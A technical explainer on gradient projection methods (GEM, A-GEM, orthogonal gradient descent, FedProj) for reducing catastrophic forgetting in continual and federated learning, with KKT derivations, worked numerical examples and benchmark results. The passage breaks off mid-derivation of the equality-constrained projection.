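# Gradient projection against catastrophic forgetting in sequential and federated training

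## Why training on new data erases what a network learned before

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of performance on earlier data when a neural network trains on new data. Gradient projection methods are designed to prevent this by altering each training update so that, at least to a first approximation, it does not harm what the network learned before. Researchers use these methods in continual learning, where one network learns several tasks in turn, and in federated learning, where many phones or institutions train one shared network without sharing their data.

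Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, trace the problem to the 1980s. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that forgetting would be mild because the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. The changes don't cancel out, and McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) found that simple networks forgot drastically after even a little training on new data. The same network can learn both tasks if it sees their examples mixed together, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the forgetting. Companies that want to add new data therefore tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on all the data, at great expense. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (November 2026) still describes forgetting as a long-standing obstacle, and explores whether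 it is partly a side effect of networks representing their data badly.

### What a training step does to the old loss

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. For example, a network that classifies images of digits uses its weights to compute a probability for each of the ten digits from an image's pixels. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples.

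The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Taken together, the entries form a vector that points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way. With θ for the weights, g for the gradient and η for a small positive step size, the rule is:

θ_new = θ − ηg

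Training repeats this step thousands of times, usually estimating g from a small batch of examples. The rule uses no data outside that batch.

Now suppose the network has already learned from some earlier data. Let L_old be its loss on that data and g_old the gradient of L_old at the current weights, while g is the gradient of the loss on the new data. If the step is short enough that the old loss behaves like a straight slope along it, then:

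L_old(θ − ηg) ≈ L_old(θ) − η⟨g, g_old⟩

The term ⟨g, g_old⟩ is the inner product: multiply the matching entries of the two vectors and add up the results. It is positive when the vectors point less than 90 degrees apart, zero at exactly 90 degrees, and negative beyond that. So a step on the new data lowers the old loss when the two gradients roughly agree, and raises it when they point more than 90 degrees apart. (Put g in place of g_old and the change is −η times the squared length of g, which is never positive. That's why the step helps the new data.)

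For example, take a network with two weights, where g = (2, −3), g_old = (1, 2) and η = 0.01. The inner product is 2 − 6 = −4, so the old loss rises by about 0.04, while the new loss falls by about 0.01 × 13 = 0.13. Both losses would fall if the first weight decreased, but the gradients have opposite signs for the second weight, and its contribution of −6 outweighs the first weight's 2. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) uses the sign of this inner product to test whether an update would damage an earlier task.

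The sign of the inner product between old and new gradients mostly predicts forgetting in real models. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained each of five language models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on questions it had got wrong, then checked which of its previously correct answers it lost. Among the correct answers whose gradients had a negative inner product with the new gradient, they compared the most strongly negative third with the least negative third. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the largest model forgot 36.0% of the questions in the most negative third and 0.9% in the least negative third. The gap was not always this large. On medical questions, one of the smaller models forgot 12.6% of the most negative third and 11.1% of the least negative third.

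The approximation is also weakest just after the task changes. A network that has finished learning the old task sits near a minimum of the old loss, where g_old, and therefore the first-order term, is close to zero. How much the old loss rises then depends on how sharply it curves upward. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) reports that new-task gradients tend to align with the directions in which the old loss curves most. In experiments on trainable electrical circuits, *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) gradually changed a second task from a copy of the first to its reverse. The gradients became more opposed and forgetting grew, but the paper treats gradient overlap as a local diagnostic of conflict, not a complete theory of forgetting. That seems right, because the inner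 product describes only one short step from one set of weights.

### Tasks in sequence

In a typical continual-learning experiment, the network trains on a sequence of tasks and loses access to each task's data when that task ends, except perhaps for a small store of examples. Freezing the weights would prevent forgetting, but the network must also learn the new task, and protecting old knowledge usually makes that harder. Researchers call this the stability-plasticity dilemma. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, called the failure to learn a new task "intransigence". They measured it as the performance gap on the newest task between a reference network with access to all the data and the network that learned in sequence. Ordinary training choices also affect the trade-off. Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Investigation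 of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, got the best balance from dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of the network during training.

A detail of the test matters enormously: does anyone tell the network which task an example comes from? Take split MNIST, which divides the ten handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset into five tasks of two digits each. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, described three ways to run it:

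- In task-incremental learning, the network knows that the image is (say) a 0 or a 1, and has to choose between them.
- In domain-incremental learning, it doesn't know the pair, but only has to say whether the digit is the first or second member of its pair.
- In class-incremental learning, it has to pick the right digit out of all ten.

Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, scored the same methods under each condition. Sequential training with no protection against forgetting reached 84.3% when the network knew the task and 19.9% when it had to choose among ten digits. The second figure is about what a network would get by recognising only the last two digits, but recognising them perfectly. Elastic weight consolidation, a method that discourages changes to important weights, fell from 99.1% to 20.6%. A method's score can therefore depend heavily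 on whether the network knows the task, which makes this condition important to check before comparing results.

### Measuring what the network kept

The usual scores come from a table of accuracies. After each task, the experimenter tests the network on every task so far. Here is an invented example with three tasks:

| After training on | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 | Accuracy on task 3 |
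|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.80 | – | – |
| Task 2 | 0.85 | 0.90 | – |
| Task 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

*Average accuracy* is the mean of the bottom row: (0.60 + 0.70 + 0.95) / 3 = 0.75.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced *backward transfer*, the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks from just after the network learns each one to the end of training. Here it is [(0.60 − 0.80) + (0.70 − 0.90)] / 2 = −0.20. A negative value means forgetting, while a positive value means that later training improved accuracy on the earlier tasks.

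The *forgetting measure*, from Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, is the average drop in accuracy on earlier tasks, from the best accuracy the network reached on each one before training on the last task to its final accuracy. Here it is [(0.85 − 0.60) + (0.90 − 0.70)] / 2 = 0.225. This is larger than the drop in backward transfer because accuracy on task 1 rose to 0.85 while the network was learning task 2, and the network then lost that gain too.

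Neither average accuracy nor a measure of forgetting is enough alone. A network that scores 0% on the first of two tasks and 100% on the second has the same average accuracy as one that does the reverse, though the first forgot everything and the second learned nothing new. A network can also forget nothing but learn poorly. In an experiment by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato on 20 tasks, training a separate small network for each task gave a backward transfer of zero but an average accuracy of only 0.56, against 0.83 for one network that saw all the data shuffled together. Longer training made forgetting worse in the same experiment. When a single unprotected network made five passes over each task instead of one, its backward transfer fell from −0.08 to −0.40 and its average accuracy from 0.53 to 0.43.

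That experiment used rotated MNIST, in which each task rotates the digits by its own fixed angle between 0 and 180 degrees. Permuted MNIST and split CIFAR-100 are also common in this literature. Permuted MNIST shuffles the pixels of every image in a fixed way that differs from task to task, so the images look like noise to a person, but the network can still learn them. Van de Ven and colleagues noted in their 2022 comparison that the field had largely dropped permuted MNIST as too artificial. Split CIFAR-100 divides small colour photographs in 100 classes into tasks with different classes, most often 20 tasks of five classes each, though the 2022 comparison used ten tasks of ten.

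Tuning is also a problem, because a researcher who tries many settings on the full sequence has in effect trained the method on every task many times. In *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018) therefore chose settings on three of the 20 tasks and reported results on the other 17, with a single pass over the data.

### Federated averaging and its two kinds of forgetting

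Federated learning trains one shared network on data that stays on many separate devices or in separate institutions, which the literature calls clients. The standard algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg, from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. One round goes like this:

1. The server picks a random subset of the clients and sends them the current weights.
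2. Each of these clients runs gradient descent on its own data, often for several passes.
3. The clients send their new weights back, and the data stays where it is.
4. The server averages the returned weights, giving each client influence in proportion to its number of examples, and the result becomes the new shared model.

Clients take many steps per round because communication is slow and computation on the device is fast. This works well if every client's data is a random sample of the whole (IID, for "independent and identically distributed"). But client data is usually non-IID, meaning its distribution differs between clients. For example, each person's phone holds that person's own photographs.

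McMahan and colleagues split MNIST among 100 clients so that most held examples of only two digits. In the setting with five local passes that took the fewest communication rounds, a small image network needed 229 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, compared with 20 when they shuffled the data before splitting it.

Most later experiments use a Dirichlet partition, which makes the skew adjustable. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, drew each client's mix of classes at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of proportions. When its parameter α is very large, all clients have the same mix, and as α approaches zero each client holds a single class. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of photographs, plain federated averaging reached 30.1% accuracy in the most skewed settings, compared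 with 86.0% for ordinary training on the pooled data. Researchers have not agreed on which α counts as "severe" skew. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) calls α = 0.5 severe, but α = 0.1 is also common and much more skewed.

Forgetting takes two forms, which *FlashbackCL* (Ojewale, Chis and colleagues, 2026) calls spatial and temporal, and they call for different remedies.

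*Spatial forgetting* happens within a round, even if no client's data changes. A client receives a shared model that can recognise ten classes, trains it on the two or three classes it holds, and sends back a model that is worse at the rest. Shoham, Avidor and colleagues (2019) drew the analogy with continual learning in *Overcoming Forgetting in Federated Learning on Non-IID Data*, and Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2021) measured the forgetting in *Preservation of the Global Knowledge by Not-True Distillation in Federated Learning*. They split CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with α = 0.1 and tested the models before and after local training. Training raised accuracy on each client's own mix of classes but sharply lowered it on the classes the client lacked, and averaging the clients' models did not repair the loss. Forgetting increased as the split became more skewed. According to *Flashback* (2024),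 the server's averaging can also do damage, so protecting the clients' local steps may not be enough.

*Temporal forgetting* occurs when the clients' data changes over many rounds and the shared model loses what it learned from earlier periods or tasks. Dupuy, Majmudar and colleagues, in *Quantifying Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Federated Learning*, trained a language model on 50 weeks of requests to Amazon's Alexa from 10,000 devices, in ten successive five-week windows. Without stored examples, the final model forgot the earliest windows more than later ones. Letting each device keep 100 old examples reduced forgetting substantially, but keeping 1,000 made performance worse because the old examples then outnumbered the new ones on most devices.

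Dupuy and colleagues write that ordinary federated learning, with fixed data, does not suffer from catastrophic forgetting. This contradicts Lee and colleagues, but I suspect they mostly disagree about what the term means.

Dupuy and colleagues reserve the term "forgetting" for losses over time, while Lee and colleagues apply it to any class that the shared model once predicted well and no longer does. Ojewale and colleagues split a client's deviation from the long-run average into its difference from the other clients in the same round and the drift of the whole population since earlier rounds. These two effects can occur separately, and a method can reduce the damage from one without reducing the damage from the other. For instance, a penalty that keeps clients close to the current shared model offers no protection once that model has drifted away from the old data.

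Three alternative approaches aim to reduce forgetting in both sequential and federated training. Gradient projection replaces a proposed gradient with the nearest vector that does not conflict with earlier learning. Penalty methods, such as elastic weight consolidation and proximal terms, increase the new loss when weights move away from their earlier values. Replay trains on stored earlier examples together with the new ones.

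## Constraining the loss: from the Lagrangian to the projection formula

Gradient projection requires only that an update on new data not increase the loss on old data.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato built gradient episodic memory (GEM) on this rule. GEM keeps a small store of examples from each earlier task, called an episodic memory. A simpler way to use this memory is replay, but Lopez-Paz and Ranzato expected the network to overfit the stored examples and lose the general skill. Another is to hold the network's outputs on the stored examples fixed. This prevents forgetting, but it also prevents the network from getting better at old tasks, which would require changing its outputs.

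The case for forbidding only increases in the loss on earlier tasks is strongest when the tasks are related. A network that learns to read digits rotated by 40 degrees may well improve on digits rotated by 35, and a good method shouldn't prevent this. GEM's backward transfer on rotated MNIST was positive (+0.05 after one pass over the data).

GEM keeps the last examples of each task in memory. In its experiments, the memory held 5,120 examples, or 256 for each of 20 tasks. Below, "old loss" means the loss on stored examples. A guarantee about the old loss covers the rest of the old data only if the stored examples are representative.

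### From a constraint on the loss to a constraint on the step

Let L_new be the loss on the new data, L_old the loss on the stored examples, and θ₀ the weights when training on the new task begins. The problem is then:

minimise L_new(θ) subject to L_old(θ) ≤ L_old(θ₀)

Both losses are complicated functions of perhaps millions of weights, so nobody solves this problem directly. GEM works one update at a time and requires that no update raise the old loss above its current value, so it doesn't have to keep a copy of the old network.

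The step-by-step rule is stricter than the original constraint. Suppose the old loss is 0.50 when the new task begins, and training happens to bring it down to 0.40. The original problem would allow it to climb back to 0.50 if that helped the new task, while the step-by-step rule does not. Nor does it allow the network to cross a small hump in the old loss on the way to weights that suit both tasks. (In one respect it is laxer. If an update does let the old loss creep up to 0.51, the next update takes 0.51 as its baseline, and nothing pulls the loss back to 0.50.)

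Let g be the gradient of the new loss, as before, and let the reference gradient g_ref be the gradient of the old loss at the current weights. We want to replace g with a vector g̃, so that the update becomes θ_new = θ − ηg̃. By the same first-order approximation as before, this update changes the old loss by about −η⟨g̃, g_ref⟩. To first order, then, the old loss stays the same or falls exactly when ⟨g̃, g_ref⟩ ≥ 0.

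Half of all vectors satisfy this, so which one should the network use? The new loss changes by about −η⟨g, g̃⟩, and taken literally, this expression favours an infinitely long g̃. But the approximation only holds for short steps, so it makes sense to charge for length. Writing ‖g̃‖ for the length of g̃, a natural choice is to minimise

−η⟨g, g̃⟩ + (η/2)‖g̃‖²

Adding the constant (η/2)‖g‖² changes nothing about which g̃ is best, and turns the expression into (η/2)‖g − g̃‖². So the best update is the allowed vector closest to the original gradient:

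minimise ½‖g − g̃‖² subject to ⟨g̃, g_ref⟩ ≥ 0

Without the constraint, the answer is g̃ = g, which is ordinary gradient descent.

### Solving for the projected gradient

A Lagrangian folds a constraint into the quantity to minimise, with a multiplier that sets how strongly the constraint pushes on the solution. Here it is:

𝓛(g̃, λ) = ½‖g − g̃‖² − λ⟨g̃, g_ref⟩

The solution has to meet four requirements, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions:

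1. *Stationarity:* the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to g̃ is zero, so g̃ − g − λg_ref = 0, or g̃ = g + λg_ref.
2. *Primal feasibility:* g̃ obeys the constraint, so ⟨g̃, g_ref⟩ ≥ 0.
3. *Dual feasibility:* λ ≥ 0. The constraint may push g̃ towards g_ref but never away from it.
4. *Complementary slackness:* λ⟨g̃, g_ref⟩ = 0. Either the multiplier is zero or g̃ sits exactly on the boundary.

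The objective is a squared distance and the constraint is linear, so any g̃ that meets all four conditions is the only solution. There are two cases left to consider.

**If ⟨g, g_ref⟩ ≥ 0**, the gradients agree or are perpendicular. With λ = 0, stationarity gives g̃ = g, which already obeys the constraint. The other conditions also hold, so the update goes ahead unchanged. If the inner product is positive, the update lowers both the old loss and the new one.

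**The gradients conflict: ⟨g, g_ref⟩ < 0.** Now λ = 0 would give g̃ = g, which breaks the constraint. So λ must be positive, and complementary slackness then forces ⟨g̃, g_ref⟩ to be zero. Substituting g̃ = g + λg_ref gives:

⟨g, g_ref⟩ + λ‖g_ref‖² = 0

λ = −⟨g, g_ref⟩ / ‖g_ref‖²

This is positive, as dual feasibility requires. Putting it back into the stationarity condition gives the projection formula:

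g̃ = g − (⟨g, g_ref⟩ / ‖g_ref‖²) g_ref

The formula removes the part of g that points against g_ref and leaves the rest unchanged. Chaudhry and colleagues derived it for averaged GEM (A-GEM), their more efficient version of GEM. *Avoid Forgetting by Preserving Global Knowledge Gradients in Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (Chunduru, Morafah et al., 2025) works through the same KKT conditions for FedProj, a federated method in which each client projects its own gradients.

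Does the projected step still help the new task? To first order, the new loss changes by −η⟨g, g̃⟩. Stationarity gives g = g̃ − λg_ref, so:

⟨g, g̃⟩ = ‖g̃‖² − λ⟨g_ref, g̃⟩ = ‖g̃‖²

The last term vanishes by complementary slackness, so the new loss falls at a rate of ‖g̃‖² and stalls only if g̃ is zero. For nonzero g, this happens only if g points in exactly the opposite direction to g_ref. Otherwise, how much projection slows the fall depends on the angle between the two gradients. At 120 degrees, the new loss falls 75% as fast as it would without projection, and at 150 degrees it falls 25% as fast.

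The vector g + λg_ref is also the gradient of L_new + λL_old, the loss that replay would minimise if it gave the stored examples weight λ. A projected step is therefore a replay step in which λ is set each time to the smallest value that stops the old loss from rising, which is zero when g and g_ref have a non-negative inner product.

### A worked step, and what it leaves unprotected

Take g = (3, 1) and g_ref = (−1, 1). Their inner product is −3 + 1 = −2, so they conflict. The squared length of g_ref is 2, so the multiplier is 2/2 = 1, and

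g̃ = (3, 1) + 1 × (−1, 1) = (2, 2)

The projected gradient g̃ is perpendicular to g_ref. The new loss falls at a rate of ‖g̃‖² = 8 per unit of step size, compared with ‖g‖² = 10 without projection.

To see what happens to the old loss, suppose it is ½‖u‖², where u is the network's displacement from the best weights for the old task. This loss is a round bowl, and its gradient is u itself, so g_ref = (−1, 1) means that u = (−1, 1) and the old loss is 1. With a step size of 0.1:

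- Without projection, u becomes (−1.3, 0.9) and the old loss rises to 1.25.
- With projection, u becomes (−1.2, 0.8) and the old loss rises to 1.04.

Projection prevents most of the increase in the old loss, but not all of it. The projected step follows the tangent to a circle of equal loss, so it ends outside the circle, where the loss is higher. Halving the step size cuts the rise from 0.04 to 0.01 because the remaining error scales with the square of the step size. Projection therefore protects the old loss only to first order, and whether the small errors matter depends on how they add up over thousands of steps.

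The derivation also assumed plain gradient descent, in which the weights move by exactly −ηg̃. Most large models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that follows a running average of past gradients and rescales it separately for each weight. Either operation can undo the projection. In the example, if the optimiser halves the second entry of g̃, the step direction becomes (2, 1), whose inner product with g_ref is −1, so the step conflicts with g_ref again. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) points out that the current gradient may protect an old behaviour while earlier gradients from the same training run, still present in the average, raise its loss.

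In *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that projecting the gradient before Adam receives it preserved far more old answers than the obvious repair, which is to project the step Adam computes. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a language model, to label the sentiment of texts with codes, and recomputed the reference gradient before each of 128 updates. With one constraint on the average old loss, projecting the gradient preserved 97.8% of a small set of old answers, compared with 7.1% for projecting the final step and 5.4% for no protection. On two further sets of old answers, scored more strictly, projecting the gradient preserved 54.6% on average and projecting the step preserved 3.7%.

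First-order reasoning would have predicted the opposite, because only projecting the final step guarantees that the weights move in an allowed direction. So the first-order safety of each step can't explain why the old answers were preserved here. Projecting early may help by keeping conflicting gradients out of Adam's running averages, which shape every later step, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

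### One constraint per old task

With several old tasks, GEM imposes a separate constraint for each. Let g_k be the gradient of the loss on the stored examples of task k. Then the problem becomes:

minimise ½‖g − g̃‖² subject to ⟨g̃, g_k⟩ ≥ 0 for every old task k

Applying the projection formula to each task in turn doesn't solve this, since repairing one conflict can create another. Let g = (1, −3), g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). The gradient conflicts only with task 2. Repairing that conflict gives (−1, −1), which conflicts with task 1. Repairing that one gives (0, −1), which conflicts with task 2 again. The closest vector that satisfies both constraints is (0, 0), so the correct update is no update at all. (With only two weights, two constraints can easily use up all the room. A real network has far more directions to spare.)

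GEM therefore has to consider the constraints together. A problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints is a quadratic program, and standard software solves it. But this one has a variable for every weight, or 1,109,240 variables for the network that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained on CIFAR-100.

The dual problem is far smaller, because its variables are the multipliers, one per old task. Give task k the multiplier v_k. Stationarity now gives:

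g̃ = g + v₁g₁ + v₂g₂ + … = g + Σ v_k g_k

Substituting this into the Lagrangian eliminates g̃ and leaves an expression in the multipliers alone. The dual problem is to maximise that expression, or equivalently:

minimise ½‖Σ v_k g_k‖² + Σ v_k⟨g, g_k⟩ subject to v_k ≥ 0 for every k

For the last of 20 tasks, the dual problem has 19 variables. The solver needs only the inner products between the gradients and does not use the weights. By complementary slackness, a task's multiplier can be positive only if its constraint holds with equality. The identity ⟨g, g̃⟩ = ‖g̃‖² still holds, so the loss on the new task still falls unless g̃ is zero.

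Anyone who implements GEM from the original paper should watch the signs. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato collect the gradients in a matrix G = −(g₁, g₂, …), with a minus sign, but then use formulas that are correct only without it. Zhou and Li (2021), in *A Fixed Version of Quadratic Program in Gradient Episodic Memory*, keep the minus sign in G and correct the rest:

minimise ½vᵀGGᵀv − gᵀGᵀv subject to v ≥ 0, then set g̃ = g − Gᵀv

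In the worked example, with g = (3, 1) and a single old gradient (−1, 1), the corrected program minimises v² − 2v. The minimum is at v = 1, which gives (2, 2) as before. The program as originally printed minimises v² + 2v, whose minimum over non-negative v is at v = 0, so it would leave the conflict in place. Worse, when the gradients agree, it would subtract the part of g that helps the old task. Chaudhry and colleagues copied the sign error when they summarised GEM. The code that accompanies the original paper, Facebook's *GradientEpisodicMemory*, stores the gradients without the minus sign and solves the right problem, so the error probably didn't affect the published results.

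A full GEM update runs as follows:

1. Add the new examples to the current task's memory.
2. Compute g_k for every old task, using its stored examples.
3. Compute g on the new examples.
4. If every ⟨g, g_k⟩ is at least zero, set g̃ = g. Otherwise, solve the dual program and set g̃ = g + Σ v_k g_k.
5. Update the weights to θ − ηg̃.

The second step is the bottleneck, because it takes a separate pass through the network for each old task at every update. The quadratic program adds more computation, and the solver runs more often as tasks accumulate. Chaudhry and colleagues found that late in a 20-task sequence, GEM's gradient violated at least one constraint at almost every step. For large language models, one way to reduce the computation is to constrain fewer weights. *GEM-Style Constraints for PEFT with Dual Gradient Projection in LoRA* (Tekmen, Yin and Tong, 2026) applies the constraints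 to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

### One constraint for all old tasks

A-GEM replaces the separate constraints with a single constraint on the average old loss, so it doesn't need to solve a quadratic program. At each update, it draws a random batch from the stored examples of all old tasks, computes one reference gradient g_ref on that batch, and applies the projection formula if ⟨g, g_ref⟩ is negative. *Improved Schemes for Episodic Memory-based Lifelong Learning* (2019) describes A-GEM as GEM with its vector of multipliers reduced to a single number.

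The difference matters when the new gradient conflicts with some old tasks and agrees with others. For example, if g = (−2, 1), g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (0, 1), the new gradient g conflicts with task 1 and agrees with task 2.

GEM gives task 1 a multiplier of 2 and task 2 a multiplier of 0, so g̃ = (−2, 1) + 2 × (1, 0) = (0, 1). A-GEM uses the average gradient, (0.5, 0.5). Its inner product with g is −0.5 and its squared length is 0.5, so the multiplier is 1 and g̃ = (−1.5, 1.5). To first order, the losses change as follows, in multiples of the step size η:

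| Update | Task 1 loss | Task 2 loss | Average old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projection, (−2, 1) | +2 | −1 | +0.5 | −5 |
| GEM, (0, 1) | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| A-GEM, (−1.5, 1.5) | +1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | −4.5 |

A-GEM lets task 1 get worse because task 2 improves by the same amount. If this happened at step after step, the network could forget task 1 without violating A-GEM's constraint, which applies only to the average loss. *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024) raises the same concern. In exchange for this risk, the network learns the new task 4.5 times as fast as it does under GEM.

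According to Chaudhry and colleagues, GEM gives a better guarantee for the worst-forgotten task, while A-GEM gives a better one for average accuracy, because GEM may block an update that harms a single task even when the average loss would fall. However, if g_ref is the true average of the g_k, any update that satisfies all of GEM's constraints also satisfies A-GEM's, so GEM's guarantee for the average over the old tasks is at least as strong. In the table, GEM even lowers the average old loss.

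A-GEM's advantage is in learning the new task. It allows more vectors than GEM, so its g̃ is at least as close to g. For both methods, ‖g‖² = ‖g̃‖² + ‖g − g̃‖², so a g̃ closer to g is also longer, and the new task's loss falls faster. If "average accuracy" includes the new task, as it usually does, A-GEM may well score higher.

In experiments on CIFAR-100, the worst-forgotten task lost 0.05 in accuracy on the stored examples under GEM and 0.15 under A-GEM, but on test images the losses were 0.14 and 0.15. GEM's stronger guarantee reduced forgetting on the examples in memory, but almost none of that benefit carried over to new images of the same classes, which is perhaps unsurprising with 65 stored examples per task.

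Constraints can also cover groups of examples within one old task. In the Mistral experiments, Ma and colleagues replaced the single average constraint with separate constraints for different categories of old answers, and projected the gradient before Adam in both cases. Under the stricter scoring, this raised the share of old answers preserved from 54.6% to 77.4%, while accuracy on the new task fell from 92.0% to 89.0%. On the small original set of old answers, it made almost no difference (97.8% against 96.7%). These changes are in the direction expected from the geometry, but they vary too much between the sets to quantify the benefit.

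Chaudhry and colleagues also tried a compromise that picks one old task at random for each update and enforces only its constraint. This method needs as little computation as A-GEM and protects individual tasks one at a time, but it led to more forgetting than either GEM or A-GEM on split CIFAR-100.

All of these methods keep the inequality; an equality can rule out useful steps. Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, present GEM's rule alongside a stricter one that requires ⟨g̃, g_k⟩ = 0 for every old gradient. In the example with g = (−2, 1), the stricter rule gives g̃ = (0, 0), discarding the step (0, 1), which would have helped both task 2 and the new task.

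### GEM's margin

The inequality allows old losses to fall, but the projection does little to lower them. When A-GEM corrects a gradient, the result has an inner product of exactly zero with g_ref, as *Gradient Episodic Memory with a Soft Constraint for Continual Learning* (2020) verifies, so the average old loss stays level. That loss falls only on steps where the new gradient already agreed with g_ref.

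Lopez-Paz and Ranzato wanted more than that, so they added a small constant γ, the margin, to each multiplier after solving the dual program. They found that this favoured improvement on old tasks. In the worked example, γ = 0.5 raises the multiplier from 1 to 1.5, and the update becomes (1.5, 2.5). With the same step size of 0.1, the old loss falls from 1 to about 0.94, whereas it rose to 1.04 with exact projection. The new loss falls more slowly, at a rate of 7 instead of 8.

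That takes little computation in this case, but with the margin, the new loss is no longer guaranteed to fall. If g points directly against g_ref, exact projection gives a zero vector. The margin then adds 0.5 × g_ref, so the network takes a step that raises the new loss.

The released code makes the margin a minimum for every multiplier, so that v_k ≥ 0.5, instead of adding it afterwards. It runs the program only when at least one inner product is negative. In the two-task example, adding the margin afterwards would give multipliers of 2.5 and 0.5 and an update of (0.5, 1.5), while the code gives multipliers of about 2 and 0.5 and an update of about (0, 1.5). The margin therefore increases only the multiplier for task 2, which was never in conflict. The update also changes abruptly when g begins to conflict with an old task. If g barely agrees with every old task, the update contains no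 old gradients, but if it conflicts slightly with even one, the update includes at least half of every old task's gradient.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tried margins from 0 to 1 and chose 0.5 for all three benchmarks, which is still the default in the documentation of a later implementation, AImageLab's *GEM*. An update with a margin is partly ordinary replay, because it adds old gradients beyond what the constraint needs. GEM's positive backward transfer is therefore evidence for the method as a whole, and it's hard to tell how much of it comes from the constraint.

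### The small constant in the denominator

The projection formula divides by ‖g_ref‖², which fails if g_ref is zero. Chunduru and colleagues therefore add a small positive constant ε to the denominator:

g̃ = g − (⟨g, g_ref⟩ / (‖g_ref‖² + ε)) g_ref

Their proof inserts ε into the multiplier at the last step, but the KKT conditions don't produce it, and with ε the formula no longer solves the stated problem. Taking the inner product of both sides with g_ref shows what is left of the conflict:

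⟨g̃, g_ref⟩ = ⟨g, g_ref⟩ × ε / (‖g_ref‖² + ε)

This is still negative, so a small violation always remains. In the worked example, with ε = 0.001, the inner product goes from −2 to about −0.001, which hardly matters.

ε matters more when g_ref is short. With the same ε, if ‖g_ref‖² is also 0.001, the formula removes only half of the conflict. If ‖g_ref‖² is 0.000001, it removes about 0.1%, so the projection has almost no effect. This can easily happen just after the data changes, when the reference gradient is close to zero.

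The formula with ε is the exact solution to a softer problem, one that permits a violation of size s at a cost of s²/(2ε):

minimise ½‖g − g̃‖² + s²/(2ε) subject to ⟨g̃, g_ref⟩ ≥ −s

A small ε penalizes violations heavily, but the penalty depends on their absolute size. If g_ref is tiny, even a gradient pointing directly against it produces a tiny inner product, so the softer problem allows the violation. GEM's released code has the same feature because it adds 0.001 to the diagonal of the matrix in the dual program, and AImageLab's version keeps that default. With a single old task and no margin, the code gives the same result as the formula with ε.

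To first order, this does little harm because the old loss is nearly flat where g_ref is tiny. Most of the damage there comes from curvature, which exact projection doesn't control either. Still, exact projection would remove the component of g along g_ref, which can be large even when g_ref is short. To keep this protection, an implementation can make ε much smaller than the typical ‖g_ref‖², or drop ε and skip the projection only when g_ref is exactly zero. Dropping ε doesn't risk an enormous update, because the correction λg_ref is never longer than g.

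A more consequential difference is that the FedProj pseudocode applies the correction at every step, whereas the derivation in the same paper applies it only when ⟨g, g_ref⟩ is negative. Run as written, the pseudocode would also remove the part of each client's gradient that helps the shared model, turning the inequality constraint into an approximate equality.

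## Protecting the network's outputs and activations instead of its loss

Some methods deliberately impose an equality constraint by holding fixed what the network computes on old data. This blocks updates that would change those values in either direction. Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) preserves the network's final outputs, while orthogonal weights modification (OWM) and gradient projection memory (GPM) preserve the outputs of every layer.

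### What the loss gradient leaves out

The argument for protecting outputs comes from Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Let f_j be the logit for class j and a_j its probability, and let y_j be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With the standard cross-entropy loss, the loss gradient for one example is:

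∇L = Σ_j (a_j − y_j) ∇f_j

Each output gradient ∇f_j is the direction in weight space that raises logit j fastest. Its factor in the loss gradient is the network's error on that class. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, that class's factor is −0.001 and the other factors add up to 0.001. The loss gradient is then tiny, but the output gradients can still be large, and a big enough step along one of them would ruin the prediction.

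This matters most when a method averages over examples, as A-GEM does. An example at a probability of 0.5 has an error factor 500 times as large as that of an example at 0.999, so a few badly fitted examples can determine the reference gradient while the best-learned ones hardly affect it.

*Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (Störk, 2026) shows that if a network has learned the old task perfectly, then under squared loss the old loss rises by exactly half the mean squared change in the outputs on old data. Measuring output changes therefore captures the damage from curvature, which a first-order constraint on the loss misses.

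GEM and A-GEM have to keep old examples, which may be impossible if the data is private. OGD instead computes its directions once, at the end of each task, and can then discard the examples.

### The equality-constrained projection

Let M be a matrix whose columns are an orthonormal basis of the protected subspace, meaning that they have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Then MᵀM = I, and the problem is:

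minimise ½‖g − g̃‖² subject to Mᵀg̃ = 0

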